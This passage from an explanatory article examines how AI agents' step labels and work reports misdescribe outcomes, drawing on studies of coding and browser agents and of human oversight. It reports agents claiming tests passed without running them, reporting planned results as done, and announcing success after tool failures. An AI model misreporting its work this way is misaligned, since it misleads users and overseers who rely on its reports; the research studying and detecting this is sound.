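Names did little harm in another test, where a model had to identify the type of a variable, such as a number or a piece of text, in code where nearby lines settled the answer. Changing only the variable's name moved accuracy by at most about three percentage points, sometimes upward, and no misleading name caused a statistically significant loss. The clear evidence nearby was enough for the model to get the type right about as often as before. An error message directly beside the Save button might similarly keep the button's label from misleading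 a model, whereas a failure that appears only several screens later might not.

A model that ignored names altogether would have more trouble telling what some programs are for. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the informative names in Python classes and had models summarize the code. GPT-4o's score for summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognized a Minesweeper program when it had the original names, but without them it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid. On solutions to programming puzzles, where names are mostly single letters and the algorithm reveals the purpose, GPT-4o lost only about three points.

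The line-by-line description corresponds to an operation label such as "Left click on Save in Addresses". A model arrives at a typical purpose through largely the same clues that let it recognize any purpose, so a developer can't just remove them.

An action log is harder to label than these programs because a self-contained function includes everything needed to work out what it does, while the result of a click on Save depends on website code the labeler never sees. The labeler therefore has to rely more on the button's name. However, a button named Save rarely does something unrelated, and ordinary software has few names like the deliberately misleading ones in these experiments. The percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for step labels, but the direction of the errors does carry over, toward what the words normally mean.

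### Will stronger models with better evidence outgrow the error?

The models tested may have been weak or poorly informed, and better ones may read the screen and report what happened. Several results support this explanation. Llama 2 was misled less than PaLM 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69.1% of the questions about reordered clips correctly, while most other models scored 25% or lower. In the type-identification test, names had almost no effect when the local evidence was decisive.

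The evidence on size alone is less encouraging. Sethuraman and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The larger version detected more visible oddities (56.2% against 19.3%), but did no better on disruptions of order or continuity (2.8% against 2.9%) or on black clips (14.9% against 15.6%). On summaries of clips with a missing action, the larger version passed 25% of the time and the smaller one 18%.

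Cohen and colleagues ran their two-stage method, without fine-tuning, on Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Mind2Web, the larger model identified more of what the user wanted (recall of 0.859 against 0.792), but a slightly larger share of what it wrote was not part of the user's intent (precision of 0.700 against 0.717). The pattern was the same on AndroidControl.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The newest in the video tests date from 2025, and Shen and colleagues, who published in September 2026, used models as old as GPT-3.5-turbo. Current models are considerably more capable and very likely read ordinary error messages more reliably. The percentages above therefore probably overstate how often the best current models would discount plainly visible evidence. They are more useful as a guide to the kinds of mistakes to test for.

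Better reading can't correct mistakes caused by missing evidence. Suppose the labeler of the 960 address changes is replaced by a perfect reader, one that recognizes every visible error message and never misreads a success. The 9 false alarms disappear, and total mistakes fall from 21 to 12. Those 12 are rejections whose message wasn't on the screenshot, perhaps because it appeared a second later. To this reader, they look the same as the 900 successes, so the most probable account is still that deliveries switched. Some changes leave no visible trace at all. A more capable model could recognize that the result isn't shown and write "Submitted a new address", if its instructions allow a label without a result.

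A second screenshot, taken after the page has finished responding, could reveal the other 12 rejections even to a weaker model. It would help less with case D, the price check, because the save succeeds there too. The prior odds favor a real switch by 900 to 15, or 60 to 1, so a price check becomes the more probable purpose only if evidence from outside the step is more than 60 times as common among price checks as among real switches.

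## Labels an agent writes from its own plan

An agent can also label the steps it performs. If it clicked Save only to see a shipping price (case D), it knows that purpose without having to infer it from screenshots. It can write "Save the address to see the shipping price", a label that an outside model would rarely have enough evidence to choose. But knowing why it clicked doesn't help the agent predict whether the site will accept the address.

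### Where the text comes from

Agents write short texts about what they are doing as they work, and software can display these as labels. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long tasks in business software, using a framework in which the agent writes an evaluation of its previous action, a memory note and a next goal at each step. The agent's evaluation of a click therefore appears one step later, next to its goal for the following action.

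Coding agents attach descriptions to their commands. For example, *tool_inputs.rs*, a file of third-party code for working with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, shows the command `ls -la` with the description "List files in current directory". The agent sends both in one request, before the command runs. Unlike a developer's preset phrase, the description can fit the particular call.

When the agent finishes, it usually writes a work report, a message that summarizes the whole task or session. A work report is not a step label, although software could take a sentence from it to caption a step.

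| Text | When the agent writes it | Possible wording if the site rejects the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Next goal | Before the click on Save | "Save the new address so that deliveries switch" |
| Description of the tool call | With the request to click, before the click happens | "Switch deliveries to the new address" |
| Comment after the result | After the site responds | "The site rejected the postcode" |
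| Work report | After the last step | "The address is unchanged because the site rejected the postcode" |

The next goal and the description can't mention the rejection, because it hasn't happened yet. Let K stand for everything the agent had seen before it acted. The agent produces an advance label L from K and its chosen actions A, perhaps with some randomness, so

I(L; O | A, K) = 0,

provided that the label itself doesn't influence the outcome O. To someone who knows what the agent knew, the label reveals nothing more about the outcome. It can, however, reveal the actual purpose, which a template label can't do for segments with the same actions.

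In the earlier count of 1,000 address changes, an agent that always stated its purpose accurately would label the 15 price checks correctly. If readers took its labels as results, 915 would be right, compared with 900 for the template. The other 85 exceptions would still have misleading labels, but readers could identify all of them from an accurate failure status and the previous address, as they could with the template.

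### When the comment after the result repeats the goal

A comment written after the site responds can correct the plan only if the agent checks the response. In one SaaS-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had to process an expense claim across three applications. The task included entering a bill dated 20 March 2026.

At step 124 of 210, the agent noticed that the bill was dated 19 March. It rated the step a partial success, set a goal of correcting the date and clicked Edit Bill. By step 165 it had recorded the payment. It wrote "Verdict: Success" and ticked off both the bill and the payment on its to-do list. In its final message, it described the bill as "dated 2026-03-20", but the date in the accounting software was still 19 March.

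The verdict at step 165 was right about the payment, which had gone through, but the agent mistakenly marked the bill as done too, without checking its date again. A label based on the agent's goal at step 124, "Fix the bill's date", would have described what the agent was trying to do, but the date had not been fixed. Shi and colleagues suggest that the final summary drew more on planned intentions than on observed results. This seems right, since the agent reported the date it had planned even though it had seen a different one 86 steps earlier.

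In another task, the agent had to create a company customer named Arcturus Digital. At step 258, it planned to select "Elena Vasquez" as the display name, fill in the company name and save the form. At step 259, it wrote that it had created the customer "Arcturus Digital", but the software had created an individual customer named Elena Vasquez, with Arcturus Digital stored as her company. The agent then attached invoices and a payment to the wrong kind of customer, and it lost 10 of the task's 33 points because of the mistake.

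Here the error occurs in a single step. The agent reported what it had meant to create with the form, and nothing on the screen plainly contradicted it. A later balance report showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected amount, which the agent took as confirmation. Shi and colleagues chose both cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how often agents misjudge their own steps.

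An agent may also write a false comment directly after an error message. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 596 agent runs for testing whether auditors can find unsafe steps. In one run, the lookup of a hotel's address fails, but the agent announces that it has "successfully retrieved all addresses" and supplies one anyway. The collection's categories also cover an agent that tells the user an email was sent after the email tool returned a failure. But 536 of the runs are synthetic, and the researchers deliberately inserted the mistakes in the risky ones, so the collection does not show how common the error is.

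### Comparing the plan, the log and the work report

There is much more evidence about work reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) examined whether these reports drift toward the agent's original plan. The study used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the sessions.

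They compared three records of each session:

- The plan is what the agent stated it would do, either in prose or in a structured task list.
- The log is the sequence of tool calls that the software recorded.
- The report is the agent's final message to the user.

A language model extracted individual claims from the reports and intentions from the prose plans. Fixed rules then sorted the claims, intentions and logged tool calls into six types of action, including READ, WRITE and EXECUTE. This turned each record into a sequence that the researchers could compare with the other two.

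The average report referred to only 9.4% of the logged actions. Some omission is unavoidable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. When a model reconstructed the types of action from the report alone, its average F1 was 0.202.

To measure drift, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the longest common subsequence, or LCS. This is the longest series of action types that appears in two sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. If P is the plan, L the log and R the report, and |P| and |R| are the lengths of the plan and the report, then

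Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Repair index = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

Here L stands for the log rather than a label. Divergence is 0 when the whole plan appears in the log in order, and 1 when none of it does. The repair index runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log, and negative when the reverse is true.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests (READ, WRITE, EXECUTE). It actually reads the file, edits it, reads it again and makes another edit, so the log is READ, WRITE, READ, WRITE. Two of the three planned actions took place in order, which gives a divergence of 1/3. The repair index depends on what the agent then reports:

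| Work report | Action types | Fit to plan | Fit to log | Repair index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Edited the file and ran the tests" | WRITE, EXECUTE | 2/2 | 1/2 | +0.5 |
| "Edited the file" | WRITE | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0 |
| "Edited the file, then reread it" | WRITE, READ | 1/2 | 2/2 | −0.5 |

All three records were available for 2,327 sessions. The median repair index was zero, and the index was positive in 38.7% of sessions, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. The index tended to rise as execution diverged from the plan, with a Spearman correlation of 0.548 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two always rise together). In the sessions with the highest divergence, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work the agent had done.

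Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If the whole plan appears in the log in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log, so the index can't be above zero. More generally, the index can't exceed divergence × |P| / |R|, a limit that rises as the agent departs from its plan. In the example, the limit is 1/3 × 3/2 = 0.5, which is the first report's index. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 95% of the effect remained after controlling for the lengths of the three sequences, but this control doesn't remove the limit. Repeating the analysis with reports swapped between sessions would better show how much of the correlation reflects the agents' reporting.

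According to the paper, the result shows only that the sequence of actions implied by a report is closer to the plan when plan and execution differ. It doesn't show intent or inaccurate reporting of outcomes. Agents may use the plan as an outline for their summaries, or training may favor a coherent story, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. The study covers only coding sessions, and the drift analysis leaves out sessions without a recoverable plan. Reports have a median of four claims, so the index can take only a few values.

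In hand checks, the language model extracted plans reasonably well (F1 of 0.814) but too often judged that the log supported a claim. Of 99 sampled claims, it accepted 67%, while the human coder accepted 36%. The paper therefore draws no conclusions from the model's estimate of how many claims were unsupported.

In one session from the hand-checked sample, the agent reported "All tests pass." The log contained twelve actions, all of them either reads or commands that searched the text of the test files. None ran the tests. In another session, the agent reported "Created PR #117" (a request to merge code changes), but it had only inspected the results of automated checks and read some files. The human coder judged both claims unsupported. The first may still have been true, since the tests might have passed if run.

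The repair index would probably miss the unsupported claim about the tests. The researchers' rules counted those text searches as EXECUTE, the same type as a test run, so a report of a test run could appear to fit the log. An agent could make the same mistake in a step label by describing one of the searches as "Run the tests".

### How often claims in work reports lack support

To find false claims, someone has to compare what the agent wrote with what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) published such a comparison in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or if the agent's records don't support it. They used SWE-chat, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, so the two sets of results are not independent evidence about coding agents in general.

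To estimate how common unfaithful claims were, they randomly selected 500 sessions and took one report from each where possible. After they excluded missing, out-of-scope and unclear cases, 435 reports remained. One author annotated these and another verified the annotations. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. The absence of a test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

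Yang and colleagues used a separate sample to classify the mistakes. They started with 1,221 annotations of inaccurate self-reporting from an earlier study and kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or corrected it. They could classify 339 claims from 258 of these cases.

| Category | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | "Done", although the agent had pushed the changes to the wrong repository |
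| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | "All clean", based on output that showed only that a code check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio presented as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A fix reported as part of a merge request that had closed before the fix existed |

Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The 69.3% applies only to claims that users noticed and agents admitted. Users may notice overstated success more easily than a faulty explanation, because they find that the software still doesn't work. The share of overstated success in a random sample of reports could therefore be lower.

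Overstated success has three subtypes. In 110 claims, the agent presented incomplete work as complete, and in 71 it promised behavior that failed under some condition. In another 56, it treated a real edit or a limited check as proof of a further effect.

This last subtype is the closest to a step label that names the typical purpose. In one case, an agent added code to set up database tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist". Such code would normally create the tables, but the setup routine discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment, so the user got the same missing-table errors as before. The label "Switched deliveries to the new address" is wrong in the same way when the site rejects the postcode.

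Yang and colleagues used their categories to develop FaithDetector, a checker built on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It identifies the checkable claims in a report, compares them with the records from before the report, and returns a judgment with evidence for each claim. FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims) of 93.06%. A baseline that used the same model and records, but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, reached 80.42%.

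The evaluation covered 2,356 claims with settled annotations. Based on the published precision and recall, 484 of these, about 21%, were unfaithful. FaithDetector flagged 421 of the 484 and raised 42 false alarms, while the baseline flagged 289 and raised 78. The same team developed the detector and annotated the claims, and they acknowledge that the detector and the annotations may share errors.

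One false alarm concerned a report that `npm install`, which installs software packages, had created package-lock.json. The file had not existed before, and the installation had succeeded in that directory. The annotators accepted the file as a normal side effect, but FaithDetector flagged the report because nobody had checked afterwards that the file was there. The annotators' view seems reasonable, since a successful installation almost always creates this file and is therefore good evidence that it exists. Clicking Save is much weaker evidence that a new delivery address was stored.

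### Failures that users describe

Users in other communities report similar problems. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find accounts of agents handling delegated tasks badly. They sorted the 6,623 failures they found into 23 categories. They classified 679 of them (10.3%) as "execution misrepresentation", meaning that the agent's account of its actions didn't match what it did.

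Another 763 failures (11.5%) are execution deviations, in which the agent departed from the expected procedure, such as a plan it had proposed. If the agent had written its step labels from that plan and never revised them, some labels could describe work it skipped or did differently.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios that a language model had written from real posts. In one scenario, a coding agent reports "Created docs/api/overview.md" and says it updated three other files. The new file is empty and the others are unchanged. "Created" is literally true of the empty file, but the user had asked for a file containing a drafted section. The participants who rated execution misrepresentation tended to consider it serious and hard to notice.

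The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work. People are more likely to post about failures that are memorable or damaging. The ranking of the 23 failure categories by number of Reddit reports had almost no correlation (0.031) with their ranking by how many survey participants had experienced them.

### What work reports can suggest about step labels

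The rates from SWE-chat shouldn't be applied directly to step labels. A work report condenses dozens of actions into a few claims, often broad ones such as "Done". A step label covers much less, and an agent that writes one just after acting has the relevant evidence at hand. Such labels may well be wrong less often than a report's claims.

An agent that labels a step in advance has no result to check. Even in work reports, where agents had the chance to check every result, about a fifth of the claims in Yang and colleagues' evaluation were unfaithful. If readers take labels written in advance as results, the labels will mislead them whenever a step fails to achieve its purpose, so the error rate depends on how often steps fail.

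The kinds of mistake are likely to carry over better than the rates. The agent that added code to set up tables treated an edit as proof of its usual effect, and the agent with the expense claim reported a planned date instead of the one it had seen. Either mistake can occur in a single step label. The Arcturus Digital comment shows that an agent can make this kind of mistake about a form it has just submitted.

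False step labels might also lead to false work reports. In the expense case, the agent ticked off the bill on its to-do list before it reported the wrong date. If an agent consults its earlier goals and labels when it writes a report, it could report something it only planned to do as done. Researchers could test this by having an agent write two reports on the same session, one with its earlier labels available and one with only the tool calls and their results.

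## Steps that failed, were unnecessary or served another purpose

Correcting a label requires evidence about the particular step, however the label was produced. In the address example, that evidence comes after the click on Save in case B, before it in case C, and from outside the step in case D. Whether a labeler has that evidence depends on what the recorder captured and what the user or agent did next.

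### Failures that change almost nothing on the screen

A screenshot shows only part of a computer's state. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, a test of whether models understand changes on a desktop computer, write the state at time t as

sₜ = (vₜ, hₜ, pₜ, rₜ, cₜ).

The state sₜ has five parts: what is visible on the screen (v); the hidden state of applications, such as unsaved edits or the contents of the clipboard (h); persistent state, such as saved files (p); the running processes (r); and the context of the task (c). A screenshot is oₜ = R(sₜ), where R draws the state on the screen. R leaves out so much that different states can produce nearly the same picture. Screenshots of a saved and an unsaved file, for instance, may differ by a single character in the title bar. The picture can also change when nothing important has changed, as when a cursor blinks.

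| Kind of state | What it contains if the save failed | Where a labeler could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | An error message beside the postcode | A screenshot taken after the site responds |
| Hidden | A form with an address that the site has not accepted | Perhaps a small marker, or a warning when the user leaves the page |
| Persistent | The old address in the site's database | The address page, if someone opens it again |

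Even when a step's result is visible on screen, the log may store it with the next step. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes AgentNet, a dataset of people's recorded desktop tasks that pairs each action with a screenshot from just before it and adds one last frame at the end of the recording. In a log like this, the result of the click on Save appears in the next action's screenshot. If the step ends at Save, a labeler that receives one step at a time never gets that screenshot.

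People made 50 recordings of office work on Linux for Desktop-Delta Bench. In the main task, a model gets three shuffled screenshots from one recording and has to put them in order. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to pick it out without being told whether the set contains one. Random guessing would succeed 8.3% of the time.

One category, with 106 sets, concerns hidden state. Its recordings show actions such as saving a document and reopening it to check the edits, or waiting for a file conversion to finish in the background. The table gives the share of these sets that each model got completely right.

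| Model | Screenshots only | With the task instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.4% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 43.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.9% | 43.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 32.5% | 34.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.8% | 29.2% |
| Holo 3.1 | 28.3% | 29.7% |

All eight models did much better than chance, but even the best got about a third of the sets wrong. Hidden state was not unusually hard for them. With screenshots only, each model scored within three points of its result on all 463 sets. Companies have released stronger models since Pillai and colleagues ran the test in July 2026.

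The instruction helped every model in this category, although it lowered the average score on sets without a foreign screenshot by 2.2 points. It may have helped because an instruction to save, reopen and verify a document also gives the expected order of events, so a model can answer partly from the plan. That works when the person carried out the plan but could mislead a labeler when a save failed.

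These scores don't measure how often labels are wrong, since none of the questions are about whether a save succeeded. The reviewers also discarded sets whose order they couldn't determine from the screenshots. This makes the test fair, but it probably excludes the case that matters most here, a failed save that looks exactly like a successful one.

A second task comes closer to showing how little some actions change the screen. The model has to identify an action from one screenshot taken before it and one taken after. The best result for typed text was 84.4% exactly right, but for key commands such as Ctrl+S it was only 46.4%, even though the reviewers had kept only pairs from which they could identify the action. A log normally records the keystroke, so a labeler wouldn't have to guess it but would still have to find out what it did.

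### When the agent carries on regardless

An unchanged screen can show that a step failed. *MobiFlow* (2026), which tests phone agents on 240 tasks in 20 apps, describes agents that make a mistaken tap, stay on the same page, and continue as though the next page had opened. The paper says this happened "occasionally" but gives no rate.

Comparing the screenshots before and after the tap would reveal the failure. The list of actions may not, because the agent chooses its next actions for the page it expected to reach, so the list can look like one from a successful run. The same could happen with the rejected postcode. If an agent misses the error and goes on to order shoes, a labeler that reads ahead will see the kind of action that usually follows a successful address change. Later steps are useful evidence only if whoever performed them noticed what had happened.

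Visible evidence that a step succeeded can also be false. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites, once normally and once with a deliberate fault. In one task, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop. It submitted the return and received a forged response with the code HTTP 200, which normally means a request succeeded. The agent declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order's status, but the shop had registered no return. The same agent completed the task on the unmodified site.

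"Returned the item" would be a very convincing label for this step, because the agent performed the right action, received a success response and declared the task done. The shop's persistent state contradicted the label, but the log would have shown this only if the agent had looked at the order again. Without that check, a reader of the log could conclude only that the agent submitted a return and received a success response.

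Six agents failed 70% of 504 runs that contained a forged success of this kind. The fault didn't cause all of these failures, because the same agents also failed about 44% of all tasks on the unmodified sites. Yin and colleagues planted every fault, so the 70% doesn't measure how often real websites report a success that never happened. They required that a competent user could detect each fault and work around it. Across all types of fault, people's first-attempt pass rate fell by 10 percentage points, while the six agents' pass rate fell by an average of 22.9 points.

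### Steps that changed nothing

To recognize that a save was unnecessary, a labeler has to know the state before it. If the document already matched the saved file, the save changed nothing, but the click and the screen afterwards may look the same as for a save that stored an hour of new work. The labeler can tell the two apart from a small marker on the screen before the click, or from earlier steps that show when the user last saved and whether they have edited anything since. A labeler without this evidence will reasonably write "Save the changes" in both cases.

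A setting that was already in place is easier to detect, provided the log has a screenshot from before the click. Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories*, mention phone recordings in which the task was "Turn WiFi on" but the WiFi was already on. These recordings show only a visit to the settings page. People who had to infer the goal from them wrote something more general, such as "Show WiFi settings", which misses the user's goal but doesn't report a change that never happened.

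The models in that study, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often misjudged whether a setting ended up on or off. People did not make this mistake when the original goal was specific and unambiguous. Some actions mean little without the previous state. For example, the same click on a switch turns a setting on or off depending on where the switch stood.

A labeler can often tell from two screenshots that a step changed nothing, but it has to know what the step was for before calling it unnecessary. Suppose someone opens a font menu, looks at it and presses Escape. The label "Change the font" would be false, since the text is the same before and after. But the step may still have been useful, because the user may have opened the menu to find out which font the text was in. Similarly, reopening the address page after a save changes nothing on the site, but it could show that a postcode was rejected.

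### How datasets mark unnecessary steps

*CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of models that judge computer-using agents, has a definition that allows for such checks. If oᵢ is the screen before action aᵢ and oᵢ₊₁ the screen after it, the action is redundant when

P(success | oᵢ₊₁, aᵢ) = P(success | oᵢ),

that is, when it leaves the chance of completing the task unchanged. Reopening the address page could raise that chance without altering the address, so it wouldn't be redundant. Annotators can't observe these probabilities, however. The benchmark's developers, the Youtu-Agent Team, found redundant actions considerably harder to identify reliably than incorrect ones, and also less harmful, so they largely excluded them. They ended up with 182 good actions and 164 bad ones.

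In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts marked each of 8,509 steps from agents' runs +1 if it advanced the task, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. A neutral step may restate what the agent already knew, run into an unavoidable outside failure such as a missing web page, or have an unclear result. Repeating a failed action without a real change of approach gets −1. The neutral mark therefore doesn't single out unnecessary steps, which can receive either 0 or −1.

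Two experts marked each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, then settled the rest by discussion. Neutral steps were uncommon, making up 2.6% to 10.2% of the total depending on the source of the tasks and whether the run succeeded.

Fan and colleagues also had 20 models mark the steps and examined the errors of the strongest proprietary model and the strongest open one. Both had more trouble with neutral steps than with good or bad ones, and often marked neutral steps as progress. The researchers suggest this is because the value of a neutral step often depends on what comes later, such as whether the agent ever uses the information it looked up. A step labeler with the same tendency would describe a fruitless search as progress. The runs consisted of messages and tool calls rather than clicks on a screen, so the size of the effect may differ for screen recordings.

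Wang and colleagues let annotators make mistakes while recording for AgentNet, because they wanted agents to learn how to recover from errors. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then compared the screenshots before and after each action, and checked the action's code and the explanation that another part of the system had written for it. If the model classified a step as incorrect or redundant, it gave the reason, and the researchers ignored the step in training. Otherwise, it described what the action had changed.

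This comparison should catch a switch that was already on. It works less well for saves, because a necessary save and a needless repeat can both leave the screen unchanged. If the model relied on the two screenshots, it could accept the repeat or reject the necessary save. To tell them apart, it would also have to check for edits made between the saves.

Leaving out redundant steps is sensible when training a competent agent. It is less helpful when training a labeler, because the data then contains few steps that changed nothing and so does little to teach the labeler any description other than the usual one.

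### Purposes that appear later or not at all

In case D, the save changed the address on file, so comparing the site before and after the step would even support the wrong label. Evidence of the step's actual purpose has to come from a later action or from the user's own explanation.

A later action may still leave a lot of doubt about a step's purpose. The earlier count of 1,000 address changes included 900 real switches and 15 price checks. Suppose 80% of the people checking a price restore the old address before the log ends, and 1% of the people who really switched change their minds and do the same. A restored address then follows 12 price checks and 9 real switches, so the probability of a price check rises from under 2% to 12/21, or about 57%. The other 3 price checks can't be distinguished from the 891 unreversed switches without some other clue.

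The person's own account can be much stronger evidence of why they took a step. For *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 54 novices to think aloud while they worked in programs such as Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. The 120 recordings contain behavior that would be hard to interpret without the narration. Repeated use of Undo can mean that the user is confused or that they are carefully refining something. A user may also move an object several times and then put it back where it started. These moves can help the user find out what they prefer, though an automated agent would treat them as redundant.

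Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted from the narration what users were trying to do at particular moments and wrote three plausible but wrong alternatives for each. The researchers checked the results and kept about 1,300 questions. The models under test received 32 frames from each video segment, without the narration, and chose one of the four purposes.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose correctly 71.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 65.4% on a stricter measure, which required it to prefer the right purpose to each of the three alternatives in separate comparisons. Giving the model a description of the user's current behavior, such as exploring options or looking for the cause of a problem, raised the first score only to 72.6%.

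A step labeler's task is harder in one respect, because it has to work without a short list that includes the right answer. The task may also be easier in another, because the labeler can read the logged actions, while these models had only frames. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, at least on questions that can be answered from the frames.

### Missed purposes and purposes the log cannot settle

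The GUIDE scores don't show whether a model answered wrongly because it overlooked a clue in the frames or because the only clue was in the narration. By Bayes' rule, if two purposes would produce the same log equally often, the log doesn't change the odds between them. If the log is much more likely to result from the actual purpose than from the typical one, and the labeler still names the typical one, it has missed evidence in the log.

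Berkovitch and colleagues measured how well people can infer the goal of a session by reading it. Two language-processing practitioners independently read 50 web sessions and 50 phone sessions and wrote down the goal of each. An annotator then compared their descriptions with each other and with the task originally assigned. Two descriptions matched fully if every reasonable way of fulfilling either one would also fulfill the other, and partially if this held in only one direction.

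| Sessions | Comparison | Match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Person and assigned task | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Web | Person and person | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Phone | Person and assigned task | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Phone | Person and person | 94% | 4% | 2% |

In the original study, the 80% and 76% are the rates at which people's descriptions matched the assigned task, but Cohen and colleagues cite them as the rates at which the descriptions matched each other. The difference matters most for the phone sessions, where the two readers agreed 94% of the time and so must often have given the same answer when it did not fully match the task.

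In many of these sessions, as with the WiFi that was already on, the task was more specific than anything the recording showed. In one web session, the user's task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only such truck on the list was also the cheapest, and both readers wrongly wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck. Nothing the user did earlier suggested that the wheels mattered, so price was a sensible guess. The readers had also been told to give the "most likely goal", which in a session like this means the typical purpose.

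Agreement between readers doesn't establish the actual purpose, since they may just share an idea of what people usually want. The assigned task shows that "cheapest" was wrong, and the log shows whether the readers could have known. If the user had first filtered the list by wheel size, the readers would have missed the purpose despite a clue in the log. Without that filter or a similar clue, they could not have determined the purpose from the log.

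These figures are for whole sessions, and mostly favorable ones. The researchers rejected 17% of the phone examples and about 5% of the web examples they reviewed, partly because the recorded actions had not accomplished the task. People might do worse on the rejected sessions, because an unfinished task leaves less evidence of its goal. A single step usually has a narrower purpose than a whole session, but the action that reveals that purpose may come much later.

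A better model may find a purpose that the current one missed. If the log doesn't contain enough information to identify the purpose, the developer has to record more, such as the request that started the session or a short note from the user.

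## Why readers rarely notice the mismatch

To catch the false label in case B, a reader would have to suspect "Switched deliveries to the new address", open the actions behind it, find out how the site responded to the click on Save, and compare that response with the label. Each part depends on the one before it, so

P(caught) = P(suspects) × P(opens) × P(finds the outcome) × P(sees the conflict),

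where each probability after the first assumes that the reader got that far. A reader who suspects one false label in ten, and then succeeds at each later part 90% of the time, will catch about 7% of them. Making the later parts perfect would raise that only to 10%.

Readers have almost no reason to suspect the label, because it reads naturally, fits the page and the button, and also appears on the steps that worked. Readers who open only steps with odd-looking labels will therefore open a rejected address change no more often than a successful one.

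A reader who opens the step and compares its four actions with the label may trust the label more, because the actions are the same as in a real switch. The conflict appears only when the reader gets to the site's response.

### People checking a computer-using agent

The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its interface displays the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, screenshots, and short summaries of groups of actions, which are much like step labels. The paper reports three studies with twelve participants each, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, and the third had a new group.

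In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once while the researchers watched how they checked the results. Among the finished attempts, the agent and participant together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, along with five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes.

The failed pizza order is very similar to case B. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could easily have checked the cart but had no reason to, because the log entry matched their request exactly.

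In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Several people reviewed only the final result, or opened the log only if something in the result seemed unlikely. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers had prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's process, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

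| Summary | Right judgments on incorrect answers | Right judgments on correct answers | Average time on incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.13% | 91.67% | 427 seconds |
| Text with links | 52.17% | 83.33% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65.22% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The gap between 39.13% and 65.22% is a difference of only six correct judgments, 9 out of 23 against 15 out of 23. Each kind of summary also had its own tasks, so the tasks for the requirements list may have been easier. Participants also spent longer on the requirements list.

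People who accepted an incorrect answer often said the process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another found the steps logical. A label that names a step's typical purpose passes this kind of check by definition. A flowchart can show that the agent took sensible steps in a sensible order without showing that one of them failed.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant lines and screenshots in the log. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were incorrect.

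| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments overall | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Incorrect answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
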